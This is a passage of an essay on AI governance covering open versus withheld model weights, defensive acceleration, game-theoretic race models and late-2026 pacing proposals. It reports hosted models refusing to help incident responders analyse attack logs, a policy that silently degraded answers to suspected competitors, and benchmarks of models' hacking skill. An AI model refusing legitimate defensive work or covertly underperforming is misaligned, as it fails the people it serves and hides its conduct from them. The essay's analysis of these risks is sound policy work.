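Tang takes the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as the example to follow. Manufacturers were reluctant to give up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and investors forced them to switch only once the treaty set a date for ending the chemicals' use. The treaty also banned trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. An AI treaty could similarly cut off the supply of advanced chips to countries that ignored its limits. This would work slowly against a country that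 already had enough chips, and hardly at all against one that made its own.

A national democracy can still reduce the danger by acting alone. If three of the five developers are in a country whose voters ban publication of the harmful model, the ban roughly halves the danger to those voters and to everyone else. But the remaining danger depends on the decisions of two companies in countries where those voters cannot vote.

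## The case for spreading AI capability widely

Licences, trusts and votes restrain only the developers that some authority can control, and no authority controls them all worldwide. Supporters of dispersed capability conclude that it is safer to let many people and organisations hold powerful AI and check one another. When attackers gain a tool that finds security holes, the people who repair software gain it too. Outsiders who can examine a model may find faults that its developer missed. A group that tries to dictate terms will face others whose AI is about as strong as its own. These arguments concern who is able to act, and don't require giving voters a say.

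### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed *defensive acceleration*, or "d/acc", in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, especially those that work without a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, which would make an engineered virus less dangerous, and software that can be mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. Buterin would rather make attacks fail than rely on the surveillance system that Bostrom described, which would watch everyone in order to catch attackers while they prepared.

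Such defences have to be in place before the attack, and Buterin does not assume they always will be. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, in case milder measures such as legal liability proved too weak. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover either every chip or none, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured country. Buterin is the best-known advocate of decentralised defence, but his proposal would let a few bodies stop everyone from using these chips, though they could not use the switch to build anything themselves.

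The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why defenders want AI models they can run themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the company's response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. The team first tried hosted frontier models, but these refused to read the material because it contained real attack commands. It finished the job on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nobody measured how much GLM contributed, and the hosted models' developers could have solved the problem by giving verified responders special access. But the team needed the analysis during a live incident, and it could use an open model without anyone's approval.

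### Error correction and resilience

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a scientific case for wider access in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he argues that "Safety is error correction" and that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. When a few companies control the most advanced AI, they also control which mistakes outsiders can look for. Anthropic, for example, adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, then reversed it after researchers objected.

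Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could use frontier-scale computing power and state-of-the-art models without joining a closed company. He concedes that the commons' budget would not match those of the largest companies.

The comparison with aviation is a better argument for investigating AI models openly than for letting anyone have them. Crash investigators publish what they learn, but regulators still decide who may fly an airliner. Scientists who could study a frontier model in a secure laboratory would find many of its faults and add independent judgement. They couldn't release the model, so they wouldn't worsen the unilateralist's curse. If the commons trained its own frontier models and published the weights, it would be another developer whose mistake could affect everyone. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", a position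 compatible with the safer option of studying models in secure laboratories.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not a separate species. They would put most defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank can often recognise the fraud. They therefore favour *resilience*, society's ability to absorb misuse and accidents, and oppose policies that keep AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers, whose failure would affect all their users at once.

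Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which would limit how fast AI transforms society and give institutions time to adapt. But defenders also work in organisations that are slow to change. A hospital may take months to install an update, while an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone. Attackers are slowed down too, for example by having to choose targets and avoid arrest, so the argument depends on which side adapts faster.

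In software, attackers have at least one new advantage. Developers of open-source programs often publish a fix in the code before users receive the update, so even when defenders find a flaw first, the fix can show attackers where to look. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Resilience would require getting updates to users much faster, which is possible for a browser but harder for the computers that run a power station.

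### A world of several AI powers

Some supporters of dispersed capability worry more about one organisation controlling the strongest AI than about criminals. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds decentralised technology, compares a *unipolar* world, in which one organisation has that control, with a *multipolar* one, in which many do. A single controller could lock in its own values and attract ruthless people who want to run it. It would also test its systems less thoroughly than many independent groups could, and its rivals might strike first if they believed it was about to take over.

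The post also lists dangers in a multipolar world. More groups could mount catastrophic attacks, any of them might attempt a takeover, and they could all get stuck in races that none of them wants. The post claims only that people have paid too little attention to the possibility that a multipolar world would be safer, and to the dangers of a unipolar one. It also suggests technologies that might help. One would follow the design of seL4, an operating system core that gives each component access only to what it needs, so that taking over one component doesn't give an attacker the rest. Systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. AI agents that can read each other's code might also keep agreements that their owners could not otherwise trust. Despite the DARPA test, nobody has shown that either idea would restrain AI systems more capable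 than people.

A comment on the post says that having several frontier AIs raises the chance that at least one is well aligned but also, as with Bengio's network of laboratories, the chance that at least one is not. The commenter hopes that people could help an aligned system win a conflict by siding with it. That would work only if the other systems could stop a misaligned one before it did irreparable damage.

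### More holders and more mistakes

The unilateralist's curse applies to people as well as to AI systems, and it conflicts directly with the case for spreading capability. If publishing something has a true value of −3, a well-meaning person with the errors assumed earlier wrongly publishes it about once in 740 cases. The chance that at least one person publishes it is less than 1% among five developers but 74% among 1,000 holders of the capability.

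Good defences can offset this, but they have to improve as the number of holders grows. Going from five holders to 1,000 multiplies the expected number of harmful attempts by 200, so defenders would have to stop 199 of every 200 attempts to keep the danger the same. That is realistic for fraudulent emails, where filters work at scale and one failure costs somebody some money. It is much less realistic for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes months and one failure could cause a pandemic. Spreading capability is therefore a good answer only where defence keeps up with attack or a single action does limited harm.

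Dickens, who prefers wide access to AI over a single dominant system, shares this worry about defence. He describes a gradual way to spread superintelligence:

1. Everyone gets an AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. A developer improves the AI by so little that the new version could not defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Everyone gets the new version, and the process repeats.

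A developer that kept an improvement for itself would risk an unwinnable conflict with the rest of the world. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of avoiding the problem of a developer refusing to share, and doubts that it addresses attackers' advantage. The plan would also need a binding international agreement, chip monitoring and a way for the other parties to shut down AI development if one party broke the rules. If governments could arrange all that, Dickens would rather they used those measures to pause AI development.

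Even if defence kept up with individual attackers, many superintelligent agents with different goals might fight wars, take revenge, or threaten torture to get what they wanted and carry out the threats. This could happen even if every agent judged the common good correctly, because each may be pursuing something else. Better estimates and shared evidence would then do little, but enforceable agreements might help. A balance of power also protects only those who hold some power, and Dickens points out that factory-farmed chickens won't have superintelligent assistants.

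### Whom withholding delays

Whether a developer should publish a dangerous model depends on who could get something similar anyway. Commey's welfare model makes this precise. A laboratory has a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses how to release it. Three groups matter:

- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or use a foreign competitor's model.
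- *Opportunistic adversaries* attack only when it is cheap and easy.
- *Distributed defenders* are the many maintainers and organisations that could protect their own systems if they had the model.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random wait. The waits are independent, and a group that has not yet found a substitute is always equally likely to find one in the next month. If λ is a group's rate of finding substitutes per year (one divided by the average wait) and q is how useful the model is to that group, immediate publication raises the group's expected capability after t years by

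q × e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. In the baseline case, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43. After one year of withholding, the chance of having one is 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. Publication would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders, so withholding has delayed defenders more than adversaries.

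That alone doesn't justify publishing. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no other way to get the model, so publication gives them nearly its full power. Adversaries can also gain more from publication than defenders do. If defenders find substitutes in eight months on average and adversaries in five years, then after a year publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one cannot take that away, but it may still keep opportunists from getting one.

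Commey ranks the policies by adding up their benefits over time and subtracting the harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. He compares them across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | What the laboratory does | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and screens users | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries who find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
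| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes it | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from eventual wide access | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once with safeguards that experts can remove | Moderate misuse, and many defenders who make good use of the model | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once with few safeguards | Very little opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |

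The shares are percentages of the combinations of assumptions tested, not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges for the assumptions, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%, but in only 7.7% with narrower ranges. The more robust finding is that removable safeguards can be worth having. They don't stop a state agency, but in the baseline they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate defensive work only 13% less effective.

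Two of the model's simplifications matter a great deal for frontier AI. First, the analyst sets the size of the loss from irreversible harm, so anyone who thinks a published AI model could end civilisation can set it high enough that controlled access always comes out better. Second, the model includes only one laboratory. When several laboratories can publish comparable AI models, the planner's choice for one of them lasts only until another publishes. Everyone then gets a substitute on the same day, but the model assumes that their waits are independent.

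### How far behind open models are

The lag between the best closed and open models therefore limits how long withholding can work. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks.

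Measures of general capability show similar or shorter lags. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

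These figures may understate the lag, because companies can have stronger models that they have not released. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six months on tests with public ones, perhaps because developers trained on material that resembles the public questions. AISI's figures are the most useful for decisions about dangerous releases, because they concern an ability that could do harm.

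A few months may be too short for defenders. In Commey's model, the chance that selected defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute, and before the public gets the weights after τ years, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy and λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. A rival that publishes an equivalent model ends the window just as the laboratory's own release would, so the lag can serve as τ. The table keeps the adversaries' baseline of 1.05 years, which is assumed here to cover only private routes, such as theft.

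| When a rival publishes an equivalent model | Deployment takes five months on average | Deployment takes two years on average |
|---|---|---|
| After four months | 50% | 13% |
| After seven months | 63% | 20% |
| Never | 72% | 34% |

Faster deployment helps defenders more than a longer lag does. If they take two years to deploy, they usually fail even if no rival ever publishes. The table's rates are illustrative, but the slow repairs in Project Glasswing suggest that the right-hand column may be closer to the truth for much open-source software. Funding maintainers might therefore improve safety more than another few months of secrecy would.

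### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a compromise between publishing and withholding. While it was training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and in the tasks the model practised by trial and error (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed this material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

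Moonshot then compared versions on its own test, which gives a model three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the results, including one for a rival Chinese open model, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
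| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal made the published model fail twice as often as the full version would have, but the model lost only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of its skill seems to come from being good at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. People with the weights can also train the model further on security material, so 81% may not be its limit.

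AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports an independent test on three new simulated networks with stronger security than before. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and still restricts, though neither could complete the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the abilities available to everyone have grown. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Five months earlier, the model's predecessor had scored 32.2% in a British and American hacking test on which the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

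Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5 kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about five months, until Moonshot made it widely available without needing anyone else's consent. Moonshot may have been right. It argues that open models help defenders, such as those who check old code that nobody else reviews, and that capability should spread gradually. But the people who would suffer from a mistake had no part in the decision, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. Moonshot is the fifth developer in the five-developer example. Its partial restraint made the release less harmful, but it still made the decision alone.

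Moonshot's standard for restraint is also relative to closed models. The company did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A developer that follows this standard will publish increasingly dangerous models as long as closed models keep improving. Open developers can also use each other's models to justify releasing their own. DeepSeek's model scored higher on Moonshot's test, so Moonshot could say that withholding its own model would change little, and DeepSeek could soon point to Moonshot's model in the same way. Each may be right that its own release adds little, but together the releases make the ability available to everyone.

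Hardware still limits who can use such models. Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro is about the same size. Small hospitals and most petty criminals can't buy that many chips, though they can rent computing power or pay someone else to run the model. The hardware requirement delays wide use after publication, giving defenders some extra time, but it also excludes many of the defenders whom open release is supposed to help.

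### Whether to ban open weights

In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla supports open models because their users own them and need no company's permission to use them. It cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. Such models are small and specialised, and a rule could exempt them while covering a model that can break into company networks.

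A national rule would have trouble with the strongest models for another reason. As Commey points out, American controls on chips may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China regulates AI services offered to its public, but it cannot recall copies of a model from other countries. To delay the next Kimi, the United States would need China's agreement or would have to slow its own leading closed models, which open developers have been trailing by months. An American ban on publishing weights would have kept Amazon from releasing Ergo, but anyone in the world could still have downloaded a Chinese model about three months ahead of it.

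## Whether the danger comes from mistaken judgement or from competition

Moonshot may have published Kimi K3.1 Pro because it expected the model to do more good than harm, or because free models attract users who would otherwise choose a rival's. The unilateralist's curse covers only honest mistakes by actors who want the same outcome but differ in their estimates of an action's value. AI companies and governments also want to beat each other. If mistakes cause most of the danger, developers can reduce it by sharing evidence or being more reluctant to act. If competition causes most of it, a developer may see the danger and go ahead anyway, so only a rule that binds every competitor will help much.

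In the example of the five developers, publishing their model has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has a typical error of 1. Suppose a developer also gains 1.5 for itself by publishing, in customers or prestige, and publishes whenever its estimate plus this gain is above zero.

| Chance that someone publishes the harmful model | No private gain | Private gain of 1.5 |
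|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, with errors half as large | 10.9% | 99.99% |
| All use the pooled estimate | 1.3% | 87% |
| Nobody makes any error | 0% | 100% |

Better judgement removes the danger when the developers share a goal, but it does almost nothing when they compete for a large enough gain, because a developer that estimates everything correctly sees that it benefits from publishing. When the private gain is only 0.5, which is less than the harm, pooling their estimates would still cut the chance of publication from 84% to 13%. So the dispute is partly about whether the rewards of winning exceed the harm that the competitors care about.

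### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries racing to build AGI. Each chooses careful or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. If either accelerates, both incur a shared penalty, which represents the risk of uncontrolled AI, new weapons or war.

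Suppose that arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2, and that a country that accelerates alone arrives first 75% of the time. When both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first and gets 6 on average, minus any shared cost. With a shared cost of 1, the race is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each cell lists country A's average payoff first.

| | B is careful | B accelerates |
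|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A gains by accelerating whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if B accelerates. The same is true of B, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 if both had been careful. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by accelerating. The remedy is enforcement, since a penalty above 2 for accelerating would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

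If the shared cost is 3 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, the race becomes a *stag hunt*.

| | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The name comes from a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take the hare. In the same way, each country now wants to be careful if the other is careful and to accelerate if the other accelerates. The remedy in this case is to assure each country that the other will be careful. A should be careful once it is more than two-thirds sure that B will be, and inspections could make it that sure without anyone threatening a penalty.

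In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(½ − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if the left side is smaller. A and B are now the values of arriving first and second, x is the chance that a careful country arrives first against an accelerating one, and c is the shared cost. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the shared cost. Here it is 2. Dividing it by c gives the confidence in its rival that a country needs before it should be careful, so a shared cost of 10 would lower the required confidence to 20%.

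The remedies can also work together. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty between 1 and 2 doesn't make care the best choice in every case, but it turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to take care if the other does. Inspections could then assure each side that the other is taking care.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, where AGI may arrive in any round. Two countries can then agree to be careful, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that they can detect cheating, that until AGI arrives they do better when both are careful than when both accelerate, and that AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. As AGI gets closer, a country that cheats has less future cooperation to lose, so governments that want an agreement have a reason to make it early.

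### Which game the AI race resembles

Landemore and Tang see the AI race as a stag hunt because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, which could ruin everyone, including the leader. They add that American companies and officials argue against binding rules mainly by warning that China would win, so ending the race between governments would also remove companies' best excuse for racing each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, the usual reason to race, then racing also makes war between great powers more likely.

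On the opposing view, a developer is better off racing whatever its rivals do. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that a developer that accelerates can gain a decisive lead if competitors hold back, and has to keep up to avoid becoming obsolete if they race. Dasdan calls this plausible but not proven, and expects enforcement to be harder than it was for nuclear or chemical weapons. The same AI models have both civilian and military uses, and developers can hide software more easily than factories, though large training runs need chips and data centres that outsiders can partly observe.

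*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, shows that much of this disagreement is about two numbers. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the chance that it does. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. Racing against a rival that holds back is then a bad bet if

q > W / (W + D)

Above that level, the race is a stag hunt. The level is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Someone who accepts the surveyed AI researchers' median estimate of 5% should see the race as a stag hunt only if catastrophe would be more than 19 times as bad as victory is good.

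The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, though this affects how much assurance a country wants before it holds back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy and a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind. This is a serious objection even if the race is a stag hunt, since inspectors might discover cheating too late.

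The two numbers may also differ between leaders and the people they lead. A commenter on the post points out that superintelligence could let someone who would otherwise die of old age live almost indefinitely. The head of an AI company who thinks this way might accept a risk that voters, or even the company's own investors, would refuse. The race could then be a prisoner's dilemma for that person, even though it is a stag hunt for most of the public.

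### When the racers disagree about the danger

Rendall and colleagues list the curse as a danger in addition to race pressure, since even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe. Mistaken judgement and race pressure can also combine. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries see the same risk. Suppose instead that the shared cost is really 3, and each country estimates it independently with a typical error of 1. A country whose estimate is below 2 thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and accelerates. The chance that at least one does so is 29%. If the other expects this, it accelerates too, even if it has judged the danger correctly. An optimist in a race can therefore push cautious rivals into taking the same dangerous step, whereas in the original curse the optimist takes it alone.

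Countries can misjudge their rivals as well as the technology. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, and they note that the US government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If each government wrongly believes that the other is racing, both may start racing. Better intelligence about each other's projects could prevent this.

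Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about races that have already begun. Tan calls the conditions in which rational rivals deploy AGI despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. On this view, even a disaster short of extinction wouldn't stop the race, since the winner would still take everything. In the stag hunt above, a larger shared catastrophe also fails to deter a country that is sure its rival will accelerate. The country gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by being careful. If the shared cost were 100 instead of 3, it would get −94 or −96. Accelerating would still be better by 2, because the country suffers the catastrophe either way.

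Tan's result assumes that the rival will accelerate and that a careful country gains no safety by waiting. If the rival might be careful instead, the conclusion can reverse. In the RAND game, with a shared loss of 100, a country should be careful if it sees even a 3% chance that its rival will be. A worse danger therefore makes restraint more attractive, provided each side can give the other some reason to expect it.

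Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One would make a developer liable for the full harm to both sides, and the other would require the winner to share the prize, as under a windfall clause. Tan argues that liability would deter unsafe deployment even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction, because the faults that could cause an extinction could also cause smaller disasters, after which courts could still award damages. Sharing the prize seems more useful between governments, which cannot easily sue each other.

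### When states would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the other assumption, that holding back alone brings no safety. In its model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and make their system completely safe. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. This gives each state a reason to pause even if its rival races.

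The outcome depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize for a safe win. The table gives the formulas' results for two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | Both race if catastrophe costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about who would win | 1.6 times the prize | 8.9 times the prize |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
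| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

Between the two limits, the states are in a stag hunt, so whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other. Both pause once a certain level is reached, but doubling one uncertain parameter reduces that level from 8.9 to 2.2, so it is unclear from the model which situation the United States and China are in. The 15% figure is also a choice, based on surveys in which researchers' answers varied widely. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

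An unequal race can have a worse outcome. Suppose there is little uncertainty, the winner takes all, and the leading state would win 88% of the time if both states took the same precautions. When the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The laggard races even when it is sure that the leader has paused, so assurance wouldn't stop it. The leader would have to offer it something, such as part of the prize, or threaten it.

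### Teams, enmity and information

These models derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

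Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. The table sets µ at 1, so that the range of the teams' abilities matters as much as the choice between complete safety and none.

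| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity ½ | Five teams, enmity ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Every team in this model knows exactly how likely a disaster is and accepts the risk because it doesn't want to lose. As under the unilateralist's curse, more teams raise the danger, but through competition instead of error. The size of the risk depends heavily on µ, which sets how much ability counts. If ability counted five times as much, the risk with five teams at enmity 1 would fall from 80% to zero when no team knew any team's ability, and from 83% to 39% when every team knew all the teams' abilities.

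The race is more dangerous when teams know how far each has got than when they know nothing, because a team that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. At enmity 1, a leader whose ability is only 0.1 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 10%. Sharing evidence that a model is dangerous can still help lift the unilateralist's curse, because it corrects mistaken judgements. Outside evaluators could therefore report a danger to every developer without revealing how far each has got. Armstrong and colleagues add that too much secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

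### What one laboratory achieves by slowing down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what a laboratory worried about a race would achieve by slowing down, when three laboratories are competing. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going slowly gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prospects of all three.

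When three laboratories race, they use 50% of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the rule that is best for them as a group, they would nearly halt capability research, using only 0.06% of their computing power for it. They would then finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one laboratory adopted that pace, the other two would reduce their share only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

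| Capability research at the laboratory that slows | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow | Share of the common rule's benefit that it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The reason is in what each laboratory counts. It bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but it gets the full benefit of arriving earlier and a better chance at the prize. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least

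N × r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a laboratory's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main case this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month, measured as a reduction in accumulated risk. Under a common rule nobody gains a lead by speeding up, so the laboratories accept a delay that reduces the danger by only 0.25%.

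Gan's figures describe a scenario and don't estimate the actual risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also picked a value of κ at which the laboratories would choose to spend 50% on capabilities, so the result can't prove that competition for the prize makes real companies race. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains 44% of the difference instead of 65%, averaged over two ways of calculating its share. The rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger it imposes on the others.

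The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race. Even if it led all laboratories to raise safety spending from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule, the risk would be 4% with the same safety spending.

In the model, the laboratories would voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real releases come later and are incomplete, and the model doesn't include foreign rivals or people who misuse what they download. Publishing everything might slow the race but still give attackers the tools that opponents of open weights worry about.

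One developer's restraint achieves little under the unilateralist's curse too, because the other four would still publish the harmful model 49.9% of the time. A binding rule would therefore help whether the danger comes from mistakes or from competition. Sharing evidence could replace such a rule if developers are merely mistaken, but it would not restrain those who expect to profit from the risk.

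### The proposals to slow down in late 2026

After Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September 2026, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Landemore and Tang report that Amodei also wanted democratic coordination on shared safety limits. Both men promised outside inspection, but neither promised to slow down alone. Their behaviour fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better under a rule that binds everyone than in a race, so it can sincerely ask for the rule while continuing to race. In a stag hunt, it may be waiting for proof that the others will stop racing.

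The appeal by more than 1,300 AI company employees is somewhat better evidence of real concern, because many employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Their decision to turn to Washington suggests that they did not expect their employers to manage a slowdown by themselves.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.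 He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

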